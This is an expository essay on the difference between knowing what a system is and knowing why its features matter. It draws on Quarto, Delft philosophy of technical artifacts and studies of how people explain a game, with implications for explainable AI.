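# Knowing what and knowing why: two demands on explanations of games, machines and AI systems

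## What is the difference between knowing what a system is and knowing why its features matter?

Quarto is a two-player board game invented by the Swiss mathematician Blaise Müller. People learn it in minutes but find it hard to master, which is partly why researchers at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, in Germany, chose it for a series of studies on explanation. They wanted to find out what happens when one person explains a human-made thing to another, and they hoped the answer would help engineers who build explanations into AI systems. The studies are based on a distinction between knowing what a thing is, including its parts, its rules and how it works, and knowing why those features matter to someone using it. A person can have the first kind of knowledge without the second, as a single move in Quarto shows.

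The game has 16 pieces, one for each combination of four traits: tall or short, light or dark, round or square, and solid or hollow. The board is a four-by-four grid, and the players share all the pieces. One player starts by handing the other a piece. The other player puts it on any free square, where it stays, then chooses one of the remaining pieces for the first player to place, and they continue taking turns this way. A player wins by placing the fourth piece in a row, a column or one of the two long diagonals when all four pieces share at least one trait, such as being round or hollow. If the board fills up first, the game is a draw. Under the rules posted at Brandeis University, the player who completes a winning line must notice it and call "Quarto", and if that player overlooks it, the opponent may call it instead. Gigamic's *Quarto*, the publisher's own description, gives the essentials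 in four sentences.

Suppose three tall pieces stand in one row, the fourth square of the row is free, and the rest of the board is empty. One piece is light, round and solid, another is light, square and hollow, and the third is dark, round and hollow. In *Quarto in higher dimensions*, the mathematician Rowlett offers a quick way to check what such pieces have in common, which is to write each as four binary digits, one per trait, and look for a digit that stays the same. In the order colour, height, shape and solidity, these three pieces are 0101, 0110 and 1100. Only the second digit is the same in all three, so tallness is the only trait they share.

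The player who placed the third piece must now hand over one of the 13 that remain. Three of the eight tall pieces are on the board, so five tall pieces and eight short ones are left. Handing over a tall piece loses at once, because the opponent can place it on the free square and complete the line. Handing over a short piece is safe this turn, because it cannot complete this line and no other line is close to complete.

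All of this follows from the rules, and a patient listener could work it out. But a listener can recite every rule correctly and still hand over a tall piece, because the danger isn't written in the rules. Experience with other games may even mislead, since three in a line threatens the opponent in Connect Four, while in Quarto the player who makes the three is the first who has to avoid handing over a piece that completes the line. If nobody fills the free square and no other line affects the choice of pieces, the players will hand each other the eight short pieces, four each, and then the player who made the three will have only tall pieces left to give. A careful player puts a short piece in the free square well before that. Rowlett describes the real aim of the game as getting the opponent to hand over a winning piece.

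Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adding Why to What?* that someone who understands a game deeply knows its components and rules ("knowing what") and also knows "why certain aspects of the game are important to consider during gameplay" ("knowing why"). They call the first side Architecture and the second Relevance, after a philosophical theory that every technical artifact has a dual nature, as a structure and as a thing with a purpose. In the position above, Architecture covers the pieces, their traits, the free square and the rule that a player must hand over a piece. Relevance covers what these mean for the player whose turn it is, namely that five of the 13 pieces lose the game.

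People can mention the same rule to explain how a game works or to explain why the rule matters. In the explanations that Terfloth and colleagues recorded, one speaker said that whoever starts has to hand the other player a piece. The researchers classified this remark as Architecture. Another speaker said the game is interesting because, after placing a piece, you decide which one your opponent places next. They classified that as Relevance. A third, talking about the same rule, found it frustrating that players always cause their own defeat by handing over the piece that beats them.

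### Four questions behind one word

A definition that relies on the word "why" can be ambiguous. In another of the recorded conversations, a listener was puzzled by the hand-over rule and wanted to know the rationale for it, since a player might have to give the opponent the winning piece. Terfloth and colleagues treat this question as the point where the conversation shifted from Architecture to Relevance. But someone who asks for a rationale may want to know why the designer made the rule or how it affects a player during a game, and answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the other.

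The word "why" can stand for at least four different questions. The table lists them for a player who has just lost by handing over a tall piece, and for a bank customer whose loan application a computer system has turned down. The loan case follows a scenario in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), with some details added for illustration.

| Question | The lost game | The refused loan |
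|---|---|---|
| What caused this outcome? | You handed over a tall piece and your opponent put it on the free square. | Your income was too low for the sum you asked for. |
| How does the mechanism work? | Four pieces in a line win if they agree in any one trait. | The system weighs income, credit score, loan amount and term together. |
| Why did someone make the rule this way? | If players chose their own pieces, one side could always win. | The bank wants fewer customers to default. |
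| Why does the feature matter to the user now? | While a line of three tall pieces stays open, you cannot afford to give away a tall piece. | You cannot raise your income this month, but you can ask for a smaller loan. |

Only the question in the bottom row is about knowing why in the sense Terfloth and colleagues described for games. Explaining the mechanism is part of knowing what, and so is explaining a single outcome, because its cause is the same mechanism operating in one case.

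The distinction matters for AI because two fields of research aim to explain AI systems. Explainable AI, or XAI, develops methods for explaining a system's outputs or behaviour to people, while interpretability research studies the inside of trained neural networks to explain what they do. Much of the work in explainable AI treats "why" as a question about causes. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophy and the social sciences can teach the field, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and concentrates on causal answers. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists six common types of explanation. One is "why explanations", which describe why a model made a prediction for a particular input and belong in the top row of the table. Another is "how-to explanations", which describe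 what change to the input or the model would have led to a different output. These get closer to the bottom row, but a list of changes that would turn a refusal into an approval is of limited use to an applicant until someone works out which of them the applicant can make.

Miller illustrates explanation with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods for entomologists. A user asks why the program labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, and learns that the animal has eight legs. Further questions reveal how the program counted the legs, and that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were spiders. These are sensible answers about causes and workings, but they don't tell an entomologist what to do with the label. The last exchange comes closest to doing so. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and is told that the program's function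 is only to classify arthropods. An entomologist could infer that the labels are worthless for pictures of anything else, but the user has to work that out alone.

Miller also reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why?". It can mean "how come?", a question about the process that led to something, or "what for?", a question about the reason for it. Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. This distinction is useful, but "what for?" still covers both the maker's reason and the user's. For a ball bearing, the two are nearly the same, because the designer made it round to do what the user needs it to do.

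Quarto shows the difference plainly. Holshouser and Reiter (2003), in *Quarto without the Twist*, examined the game without its hand-over rule, so that players choose their own pieces, and proved that the second player can then always win. The second player pairs the squares within each row, the two outer ones together and the two inner ones together, and pairs the pieces so that partners differ in one chosen trait, such as shade, and share the other three. If a winning move is available, the second player takes it. Otherwise, the second player answers each move by placing the partner of the opponent's piece on the partner of the opponent's square. No method can guarantee a win under the hand-over rule, because the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, a result Holshouser and Reiter cite from Luc Goossens.

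This is a good justification of the rule, whether or not Müller had it in mind, but it does not help the player looking at 13 pieces. Someone could follow the proof and still hand over a tall one. Justifications matter in their own right when a system makes decisions about people, so *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of interpretability in machine learning, separates "why" questions put to an algorithm from "why-should" questions. An applicant who asks why a bank should hold a short credit history against anyone is asking for a defence of the practice, and a list of the inputs that led to the refusal would not answer the question.

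The German researchers do not always draw this distinction. TRR 318's *Project A04*, the research centre's description of the project, includes under relevance both the reasons why something is the way it is and the goals people can pursue with it. This broader usage lets an explanation count as relevant even when it tells the listener only about the designer, though it is understandable because a designer's reason often does tell users what a feature is good for. The 2023 wording, which ties relevance to what a player should consider during play, is a stricter and more useful test.

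### Knowing that and knowing how

Buschmeier and colleagues use a second pair of terms, easily confused with the first, for two forms of understanding that an explanation can produce. Comprehension, or "knowing that", is knowledge of facts and concepts that a person can put into words. Enabledness, or "knowing how", is the ability to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. A beginner in programming has shallow comprehension of a loop if they know that the computer repeats certain lines while a condition holds, and shallow enabledness if they can change the number it starts from. Deep comprehension means seeing how the loop changes the value that its condition tests, and deep enabledness means being able to restructure the program to remove an error.

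A person can have enabledness without much comprehension, or the reverse. Native speakers of English say "I am reading" and "I read" in the right places without being able to state the rule, while a foreign student may know the rule and fail to apply it in conversation. Buschmeier and colleagues think that extreme cases are rare, that each form helps the other develop, and that nobody reaches deep enabledness without any comprehension. They call a good measure of both "agency", which they define as "the ability to control and adapt the (digital) environment". Agency is the most demanding goal an explanation can have, and they do not think every explanation should aim for it. Often a person wants a single fact, or needs to know which button to press, and would only be annoyed by a longer explanation.

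Knowing what a system is and knowing why its features matter can each involve both facts and skill. A Quarto player can know that every combination of traits occurs once, and can know how to set up the board and keep a game within the rules; both concern Architecture. The same player can know that a third matching piece in an open line endangers whoever has to hand over the next piece, which is a fact about Relevance that anyone could copy from a strategy guide. Picking a safe piece late in the game, with four lines open at once, also takes skill, which many players who know that fact lack.

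Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, built their test of understanding along these lines. Its comprehension part has 25 statements to accept or reject, 13 on Architecture and 12 on Relevance. Its enabledness part has six pictured game situations, each with a choice of answers, and solving them takes both knowledge of the rules and a sense of what matters in the position. The researchers predicted that explanations heavy on Architecture would favour comprehension and that explanations heavy on Relevance would favour enabledness. This hypothesis about how people learn could have turned out false, which would be impossible if knowing why simply meant knowing how.

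### Why study a board game to learn about AI?

Although the aim is to explain AI, the researchers begin with a board game, first because a game is itself a technical artifact. People made it for a purpose, so an explainer can talk about both its structure and its use. Explaining a game is also an ordinary social occasion and does not feel like an exam. Newcomers can learn Quarto quickly, which makes it easy to find participants, and it has enough strategy for explanations to differ while staying short enough to compare. Nothing in the game is hidden, either. Terfloth and colleagues point out that people explaining a more sophisticated technology may be unsure how it works or unable to see its workings. A researcher could then hardly tell whether an explanation went badly because of its content or because the explainer was guessing.

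Researchers hope that patterns in how people explain a game will carry over to computer-generated explanations. For an AI system, the 2023 study gives the algorithm's logic as an example of Architecture, and the severity of a decision or the implications of a recommendation as examples of Relevance. In TRR 318's *Between Function and Meaning*, a 2026 account of the project's work, Terfloth describes the practical goal in terms close to enabledness: "Users should become capable of taking action when interacting with technology."

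Terfloth and colleagues give two reasons why the comparison may not always hold. The first is that an explainer can describe all the important parts of Quarto in a few minutes, whereas a full description of a complicated system would be too long for anyone to remember or want to hear. The second, deeper difficulty is that the need for Architecture is often not obvious with digital products, as it is with Quarto, which no one can play competently without knowing the shapes of the pieces. People use digital products every day with little idea of how they work, and the researchers observe that interface designers try to spare them the need to find out.

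## Where does the distinction come from, and can the two sides be kept apart?

People can use a product without knowing how it works, and an engineer can know exactly how it works without knowing what anyone does with it. Around 2000, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, in the Netherlands, built a research programme on this fact, and the terms Architecture and Relevance come from that work. They were thinking of engines, television sets and screwdrivers. The theory was taken up in computing education before it was applied to the board game. Its second half became much broader there, which is when some of the difficulty in keeping the two sides apart began.

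### An engine and its purpose

Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, starts from two ways of describing an object such as a television set. A structural description gives its physical properties and behaviour in the language of physics, with no mention of what the object is for. A functional description gives its purpose, which is to produce moving pictures, and leaves out the physics. Engineers routinely connect the two. Kroes wanted to know whether the connection is logical, meaning that someone with a complete description of one kind could deduce the other.

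His example is the Newcomen engine, an early steam engine that drained mines from about 1712. Steam from a boiler fills a cylinder and the piston rises. The operator then shuts the steam valve and lets cold water into the cylinder, which condenses the steam and leaves a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushes the piston down. A beam transfers the motion to the pump rods. The physics, the design and the operator's actions imply that the rods go up and down, but not that moving them is the engine's function. Similarly, the moon's motion causes the tides, but we don't conclude that the moon's function is to produce them. If someone connects the beam to a flywheel that drives spinning machines, the engine has a new function, although every premise about the engine is the same as before.

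The deduction fails in the other direction too. Suppose that anything with function F must have certain structural properties, which Kroes writes as

F(x) → S₁(x), …, Sₙ(x).

Mine pumps need a particular up-and-down motion, so engineers can turn the function into a list of specifications. But different machines can meet the same specifications, and a machine doesn't have the function just because it meets them. Inferring the function from the specifications is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

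Engineers move from a causal claim to advice using what Kroes calls a rule of action. They know that starting the engine causes the rods to move, so they advise anyone who wants to move the rods to start the engine. This step is reliable as long as the causal claim is sound and nothing interferes, but it is not a deduction, because it adds a person who wants the rods to move. The same step works in Quarto. The rules imply that your opponent can complete the row if you hand over a tall piece, so a player who wants to avoid losing should hand over a short one. An integrated explanation, one that shows how particular rules create particular dangers or choices for the player, makes this step explicit.

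Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, made a programme of this. Neither description exhausts a technical artifact, they argue, since physics has no place for functions and a function needs a physical structure that can carry it out. They also point to a sign by which to recognise a function, which is that an artifact can perform it well or badly. (Kroes went on to claim that explanations linking function to structure are themselves normative, which De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, questions.)

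The sign was useful in a dispute with the philosopher David Baird, who wanted to treat a function as just a reliable pairing of inputs with outputs. Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *Reply to Critics*, answered that any physical system pairs inputs with outputs, and that nothing can malfunction if its purpose is whatever it outputs. A full list of such pairs is another structural description. By this standard, having a record of a bank computer's output for every possible applicant would still count as knowing what, not knowing why.

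Jeroen de Ridder, also at Delft, studied the explanations that connect the two descriptions. In *Mechanistic artefact explanation* (2006), he asks how an artifact's make-up enables the behaviour that goes with its function, and finds that human action inevitably plays a role, as when a person works Newcomen's valves. As Terfloth and colleagues summarise his 2007 argument, a designer works from an intended function towards a structure, while an explainer retraces the designer's decisions from the structure to the function.

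The comparison suits an engine, whose valves are all there for a reason. It suits knowing why less well, because working back from a rule leads to the designer's justification for it, which is little help to a player choosing a piece. Working back to the designer's reasons is also not always possible. Kroes mentions archaeologists who try to work out what a stone tool was for. They often succeed, but they do so by finding the hypothesis that best explains the tool's shape, and one shape can serve several purposes.

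### From function to everything people say about a thing

In computing education, the labels Relevance and Architecture at first had narrow meanings. *Why robots should be technical* (2020), which credits the distinction to Schulte and Budde, defines Relevance as the function that a user perceives, such as a robot's ability to drive by itself or carry out spoken commands, and Architecture as the algorithm or mechanism that produces this behaviour. The argument against Baird applies here too, because behaviour that anyone can observe from outside becomes a function only when somebody wants it for some purpose.

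Winkelnkemper, Höper and Schulte (2024), in *ARIadne*, went much further in the opposite direction. Their model is meant to help teachers and students explore digital artifacts, and the "ARI" in its name stands for architecture, relevance and interaction. Winkelnkemper and colleagues imagine aliens who arrive after humankind has vanished and examine the objects it left behind. The aliens could measure everything and would still have difficulty working out what many of the objects were for, because their purposes depended on human bodies, needs and tastes.

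So far this is Delft's theory, but in the example of an instant messenger, Relevance covers more than function. The messenger's Architecture consists of its servers, its data structures for messages and contacts, and its encryption algorithms. Its Relevance includes sending messages, but also the goals, values, laws and public debates connected with it. Some people choose a messenger because it protects their privacy, although that is not its function. Messengers have also led many people to expect quick answers from their friends.

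The gain is real because a pupil deciding whether to install a messaging app needs to hear about privacy more than about message delivery, and a theory limited to function cannot account for privacy. Winkelnkemper and colleagues cite in support Vaesen's *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (2011), which observes that Microsoft Word and LaTeX both produce documents and that people choose between them on other grounds, such as ease of use or a commitment to open software.

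Vaesen, however, would rather define a device's function narrowly and list safety, price and looks separately. His example is the Tricho System, a treatment that a Dr Geyser sold in the 1920s. It removed facial hair with four-minute doses of X-rays, often weekly and for months. It worked, but it also caused skin disease and cancer, and the American authorities banned it in the 1940s. If safety were part of a hair remover's function, Vaesen argues, the Tricho System and a modern razor would have different functions and each would perform its own well, so it would be hard to say why the razor is better.

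ARIadne avoids the word "function" and groups all of these under Relevance. It draws the result as a cloud, because what belongs in an explanation often has no clear boundary and may depend on the context. That is acceptable for a teacher choosing topics for a lesson, but it makes work harder for a researcher who has to sort sentences into two categories or wants to find out which kind helps a listener decide something. The table shows how four works describe the side opposite structure, with an example from Quarto for each.

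| Work | What stands opposite structure | In Quarto, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Kroes | The end for which people use the object | A contest between two people |
| *Why robots should be technical* | The behaviour a user perceives | Pieces change hands until a line matches |
| Terfloth and colleagues, in 2023 | What a player should consider during play | Five of the 13 remaining pieces lose |
| Winkelnkemper and colleagues | Purposes, values, laws and public debate | Whether the game belongs in a school lesson |

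Only the third row contains anything a player could use at the board. In their 2026 experiment, Terfloth and colleagues adopted ARIadne's broad definition, which includes purposes and values, but most of what they counted as the Relevance of Quarto was strategy and tactics. Their results therefore apply to the third row and are not evidence about explaining social significance.

### Legal moves and good moves

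The logician Jaakko Hintikka drew an older distinction about games that doesn't depend on engines. He separated definitory rules, which determine what moves are legal, from strategic rules, which concern what moves are good. Someone who knows only how the chess pieces move can play a legal game but isn't a good player. Hintikka was mainly interested in logic, and he complained that its teachers concentrate on the steps a proof permits and neglect how to choose the next one. Ignoring a strategic rule leads to a bad move, such as handing over the tall piece that lets a Quarto opponent win, whereas a player who keeps that piece and places it has broken a definitory rule and hasn't made a Quarto move at all.

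John Rawls explained why in his 1955 essay "Two Concepts of Rules". Some rules define a practice, and the actions they describe don't exist outside it. People can run, throw and swing a stick anywhere, but they can steal a base or strike out only in baseball. Rawls imagines a batter who asks whether he can have four strikes. If the batter knows the rule and means to ask whether four would be better on this occasion, people will take it as a joke. People can argue about whether baseball should allow three strikes or four, but that argument is about the practice and doesn't belong in the middle of an inning. John Searle later gave such constitutive rules a general form, "X counts as Y in context C". For example, placing a fourth tall piece in a row counts as a win in Quarto.

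Together, these ideas sort a game's explanations fairly well. Definitory rules belong to Architecture and strategic rules to Relevance. The reasons for having the practice belong to neither, and the justification of the hand-over rule should be grouped with those reasons. Hintikka's distinction leaves out part of Relevance, which also includes remarks about what makes Quarto interesting.

### Does a board game fit a theory of machines?

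Human invention isn't enough to make something a technological artifact, since humans also invented parliaments, but Terfloth and colleagues count games as technological artifacts on that basis. Kroes and Meijers included the word "technical" in their theory to exclude laws, parliaments, promises and stock markets, which exist largely through human agreement and often have an arbitrary physical form. They write that you can understand much of what money is while ignoring its chemistry, but you can't understand a car engine that way.

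By this test Quarto is closer to money than to an engine, because the wood the pieces are made of doesn't help explain why the tall ones are dangerous. Four binary digits could represent each piece just as well. Explainers in the 2023 study could prepare with an online version, and they explained the game without having it on the table, partly so that they would have to describe the pieces in words.

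The Delft philosophers left some room for cases like this, since they expected that their analysis might help with anything people design for a function. They also had to deal with software, which seems to lack a physical structure too, and they answered that a program is an incomplete artifact that needs hardware to do its job. That answer won't help with Quarto, because two people with good memories could play it in their heads. The better repair is to replace the physical structure with a formal one, made of rules and permitted states. But Kroes could say that physical structure contains no purposes because the language of physics has no words for them, and that reason doesn't apply to a game's formal structure, because its rules include words for purposes, such as "win".

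### Which side does the goal belong to?

"Four matching pieces in a line win" seems to be both a rule and the whole point of playing. If it is both, the distinction seems to fail for the most important statement about the game.

Kroes faced a version of this problem with the engine. His structural description was full of words like "piston" and "valve", which describe parts by what they do. He replied that an engineer could in principle replace each of these words with a shape and a material, which would make the explanation much longer but lose nothing. Someone could rewrite Quarto's rules in the same way, saying that a fourth matching piece ends the game in state 1, with no mention of winning. But these rules would leave out that the players try to bring about state 1. Michael Dummett made the same point about chess in 1959, when he argued that a person could learn the legal moves, and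 which final positions count as won, without learning that players aim to win.

A reversed game shows that the missing part matters. Suppose the players agree that whoever completes a matching line loses. The pieces, the board, the legal moves and the positions that end the game all stay the same. But when there are three tall pieces in a row, handing over another tall one is now harmless, because the opponent can put it on any of the 12 other free squares. The same structure has served two purposes, as the engine did when it drove pumps and later spinning machines.

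The sentence about winning both defines how the game ends, which is Architecture, and gives the players their aim, from which everything in Relevance follows. These two functions can be separated in analysis, but they come together in conversation. Winkelnkemper and colleagues, who draw the distinction for digital artifacts, concede that "in every real-life situation such a separation cannot be maintained", because any feature, such as a messenger's Send button, involves both how it works and what people do with it. This fits what Terfloth and colleagues found when they wrote test questions for each side: the two sets did not separate statistically. The distinction holds between questions that a listener might have, but it does not reliably divide the sentences that answer them.

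### Would a perfect reasoner need to be told?

Once the players' aim is settled, the rest of knowing why may seem to be mere calculation. Quarto is finite, and both players can see everything in it. A reasoner with unlimited time could mark every finished position as won, lost or drawn and work backwards to the empty board. No person can do this, since there are about 21 trillion ways just to fill the 16 squares with the 16 pieces. But a perfect reasoner would see the danger of the tall piece as soon as it knew the rules, and would learn nothing from a warning. On this view, Relevance only makes up for the listener's slowness and is not part of the game.

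Much of this is right for games, but not for the engine. The engine's function can't be deduced from its structure alone, because the structure doesn't specify a purpose. In Quarto, once the aim is given, the rules determine which moves are safe. But even a perfect reasoner can't work out everything this way. Perfect play ends in a draw, so the calculation ranks all the moves that preserve the draw equally, and which of them is most likely to trip up a tired opponent depends on the opponent. The rules also don't determine whether a player is trying to win, and a parent playing a six-year-old may not be.

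Kroes and Meijers considered a similar worry about artifacts and set it aside. Even if functions turn out to be reducible to physics, they argue, designers, engineers and users will still need an account that joins the two descriptions. The same reply applies here, because people explain things to listeners who cannot run the calculation, and a fact that follows from the rules may still be new to them. But if Relevance makes up for what a listener hasn't worked out, then it varies with the listener, and an expert doesn't need the warning that helps a beginner. Researchers therefore cannot measure how much Relevance an explanation contains without assuming something about who is listening.

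### Two ways of thinking about an alarm clock

The philosopher Daniel Dennett focused on how a person reasons about a thing. Someone who wants to know what will happen when they press a button on an alarm clock can take what Dennett called the physical stance and think about its circuits and the laws of physics. Or they can take the design stance, which is much less work, and assume that the thing is an alarm clock that works as its makers intended and will therefore make a noise in the morning. The psychologist Frank Keil proposed that even young children can use something like these two approaches.

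Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, review the evidence that people reason in these two ways. They use an example from William James, in which iron filings move towards a magnet and Romeo moves towards Juliet. The filings follow a fixed path, so they press against a wall placed in the way, whereas Romeo has a fixed goal and can change his path, so he climbs over. A mechanistic explanation follows the path, while a functional explanation identifies the connection between a goal and its outcome, which can hold through many changes in the means.

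An experiment in *Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014) shows what difference this makes. Some of the 252 online participants read about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckled pattern comes from a certain gene and attracts butterflies that help with pollination. They explained in one sentence why narps have the pattern, and could cite the gene, the butterflies or both. They then read about two more speckled plants, one with the same gene but speckles that served as camouflage, and one with a different gene but speckles that attracted butterflies. For each plant, they judged how likely its pattern was to be high in contrast, given that the narp's was.

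People who had explained the pattern by its function were more willing to extend the narp's properties to the plant with the same function. The corresponding link between mechanistic explanations and a shared gene was weaker. Everyone had read the same facts, so a difference in information can't account for the result. The result also held in a second experiment, in which the researchers supplied or prompted the explanation.

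Information about a function also makes people rely less on mechanism, as Liquin and Lombrozo found in five studies with 852 participants, reported in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*. The participants seemed to judge instead how well a feature's form suits its supposed purpose. This shortcut is useful but can mislead, because noses are well suited to holding up glasses but did not evolve to do so. Functional thinking still involves structure, since people must consider both form and purpose to judge how well they fit.

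Understanding mechanisms and understanding functions could be two kinds of understanding, or one kind with two objects. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld are confident only of the second, which they call the weak differentiation thesis. On most accounts, understanding involves grasping what depends on what, and mechanisms and functions are different dependence relations. But having different objects isn't enough to make them different kinds of understanding. Knowledge of statistics and knowledge of geometry, for example, are the same kind of knowledge even though they support different sorts of inference.

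They offer two tentative arguments for the stronger thesis. First, functional understanding involves a standard and a point of view. An alarm clock can wake its owner well or badly, and a fawn's camouflage is good for the fawn but bad for the mountain lion. Second, functional understanding requires less knowledge of causes, since a person can be satisfied with knowing what the clock is for without knowing whether it runs on electronics or air pressure. They acknowledge that the arguments rest on intuition and untested predictions.

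Terfloth and colleagues match mechanistic understanding with Architecture and functional understanding with Relevance. The first match is good, but the second is loose. A functional explanation is supposed to account for why a thing has some feature. In experiments by Lombrozo and Susan Carey, people accepted such an explanation only if they thought the function had helped to bring the feature about. Tall pieces can lose a player a game of Quarto, but nobody thinks that is why they are tall. Advice about play also depends on the mechanism in a way that an alarm clock's function does not. A clock that runs on air pressure instead of electronics still wakes its owner, but the warning about tall pieces becomes worthless if Quarto's rules change so that only colour counts. The psychological findings are good evidence that people reason differently from functions than from mechanisms, but they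 provide little evidence about whether a player learns more from hearing why a rule matters.

### Do artifacts have two natures at all?

Some philosophers doubt the theory. Mitcham (2002), in *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, praised the Delft project but asked why artifacts should have only two natures. One side includes physical, chemical and dynamic characteristics, and the other includes intentions, functions, uses and adaptations. He also suspected that the duality might repeat Descartes's division of mind and body, with all its known problems.

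Kroes and Meijers replied that the main divide is between properties that involve human intentions, such as function and cultural meaning, and properties that don't, such as physical and chemical ones. Every property falls on one side or the other, so there is no third nature. As for Descartes, philosophers of mind worry that the physical account of a person might make the mental account superfluous, whereas engineers plainly need both accounts of a machine.

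The second answer is the better one. Sorting things by whether they have a property will always cover everything, but that doesn't show that the members of each class belong together. Psychologists have begun to split the mechanistic side. Joo, Yousif and Keil distinguish explanations by a thing's parts from explanations by its causal history. The neuroscientist David Marr preferred three levels of description to two. On the Relevance side, ARIadne gives a law, a habit and a purpose the same label. Two classes are convenient for a first sorting, but a researcher with a finer question may well need more.

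Another doubt is whether the second side is just the first with details left out. In cognitive science, functional analysis explains an ability by breaking it down into simpler abilities, without saying what parts of the brain carry them out. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with the critics Piccinini and Craver that leaving out the structure does not make this a separate kind of explanation. She argues that it can still be separate because it refers to tasks, provided that what makes something a task doesn't depend on the mechanism. Claims about Relevance need a similar check, because describing Architecture vaguely is not enough for knowing why. Calling Quarto "a matching game for two", for example, only describes its rules vaguely.

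The most thorough criticism comes from Vaccari (2013), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*. He values the Delft work as an account of how people think about artifacts when they design and use them, but does not accept it as an account of what artifacts are. He argues that it treats matter only as a limit on the purposes people can give to things, although technologies regularly develop in ways those purposes do not explain. Text messaging began as a side feature of mobile phones, and the QWERTY keyboard survives although, Vaccari says, a more effective layout exists. Marc de Vries had already defended the theory by saying that one can observe a duality in artifacts without adopting dualism. Vaccari replies that the theory is then a framework for organising descriptions, and he wonders whether it needs an ontology at all.

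For the study of explanation, it doesn't matter whether the Newcomen engine has two natures. The argument about the engine concerns what follows from a description, so it holds either way.

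## How do people explain a game to someone new to it?

An engine's structure doesn't imply its purpose, so an explainer who covers only one leaves the listener to work out the other. To find out which people talk about, Terfloth and colleagues recorded people explaining Quarto to someone who had never played it. They sorted what the explainers said into Architecture and Relevance, then asked them why they had said it.

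### Twenty conversations at an empty table

The researchers recruited 24 pairs in Paderborn and Bielefeld and analysed 20 of them. Nearly all the participants were students, and their average age was 25. Most of the explainers had not played much. They reported having played between zero and 18 rounds, with an average of five or six. A researcher told each explainer to explain the game so that the listener "would have a chance to win", and told each listener to take an active part. The two sat across a table from each other and talked for between two and 16 minutes.

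The researchers kept the table empty, partly so that explainers would have to describe the pieces in words. They also planned to study gestures, and people can't gesture freely while holding a game piece. They discarded one conversation because the game was in the room by mistake.

Two coders then marked passages in the transcripts as Architecture if they described the pieces, the board, the rules or the order of turns. They marked a passage as Relevance if the speaker gave strategic advice, said that the game gets harder as the board fills up, or described what makes it interesting or annoying. Fewer than 3% of the passages received both labels. One was the remark that Quarto is a variant of Connect Four, from which a listener could learn about the rules or the kind of contest to expect.

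Two people sorting the same sentences will agree on some of them by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The two coders reached 0.80, but they had developed the coding manual together over several pilot studies. When three people who didn't know the theory applied the manual to three of the transcripts, their agreement with the original coding was only 0.53. Terfloth and colleagues call all their reliability figures good, which is a generous description of 0.53. Other coders might well classify many of the sentences differently.

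The overall imbalance probably still holds. The coders counted 605 passages (69%) on Architecture and 273 (31%) on Relevance. To make the totals equal, someone would have to move a net 166 passages from Architecture to Relevance.

The balance also shifted during the conversations. Architecture was most prominent in the first third, because explainers introduced parts of the game that they would need to mention later. The researchers call this "laying out the tools". Relevance was most prominent in the middle third, though it never overtook Architecture. Towards the end, many listeners repeated what they had understood, mainly about Architecture. The pairs also differed, with some explainers speaking about Relevance often and one never mentioning it.

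A larger set of recordings from the same research centre shows a similar but looser order. *Exploring the Semantic Dialogue Patterns of Explanations* (Fisher, Robrecht and colleagues, 2023) examines 51 conversations about Quarto, and *Adaptive Explanations* (Fisher, 2025) summarises the results. The coders tracked topics such as the board, pieces, goal and turns, rather than using the labels Architecture and Relevance. Explainers tended to describe the board and pieces early, then the goal and turns, and to leave tips until last. Comparisons with other games came up throughout. The researchers had expected a fixed sequence, as in giving directions, but found one for only some of the topics.

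### The reasons explainers gave

Right after each conversation, a researcher watched the recording with the explainer, stopping at selected scenes to ask what the explainer had been thinking. Terfloth and colleagues analysed 20 scenes from ten of these interviews, half from the beginnings of conversations and half from just after the conversation turned to Relevance.

The explainers gave 28 reasons for starting with Architecture, and 26 of those reasons came from their own plan for the explanation. Some thought a listener had to know the pieces before the goal would make sense. Another said, "I just wanted to create a picture of the game". In two of the conversations the listener asked for something at the start, but neither explainer gave the request as a reason for what they said next.

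The reasons for turning to Relevance were more mixed. Nine of the 17 reasons came from what the explainer thought the listener needed, and eight from the explainer's own plan. Some listeners wanted to know how difficult the game was, and one asked about strategy. Sometimes the exchange itself led to the turn. When one listener asked what the end of the game looks like, the explainer described it and added that it becomes hard to keep track of everything.

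The explainer also turned to Relevance when the listener was puzzled by the hand-over rule. Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024) report the listener's question as the explainer remembered it in *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*: "Why should I give you that piece so that you can win?" The explainer had stated the rule correctly, but it made the game sound absurd. Repeating the rule wouldn't have helped, because the listener needed to hear how players avoid giving away a winning piece.

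The same explainer had described the pieces and their similarities in detail, and said in the interview that finding these similarities was what the goal of the game really meant. The coders had to count the description as Architecture, although the explainer had Relevance in mind. This is probably common, because someone who lists height, colour, shape and solidity but leaves out weight has already chosen the features that matter in play. The count of 273 passages therefore measures how often people talked about Relevance, but underestimates how much it influenced what they said.

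A known weakness of interviews like these is that people asked to justify what they did may describe a tidier plan than they had at the time. The numbers are also small, and nine reasons against eight is practically an even split. But 26 out of 28 is a large majority, and it fits the recordings, in which the explainers did most of the talking at the start.

### What explainers expected their listeners to want

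Schaffer and colleagues looked more closely at what explainers believed about their listeners. They interviewed nine explainers before each met the listener, after the conversation, and a third time while replaying scenes from it. Their paper and the 2023 study quote the same remark from the same numbered conversation, so the samples overlap at least partly and neither study independently confirms the other.

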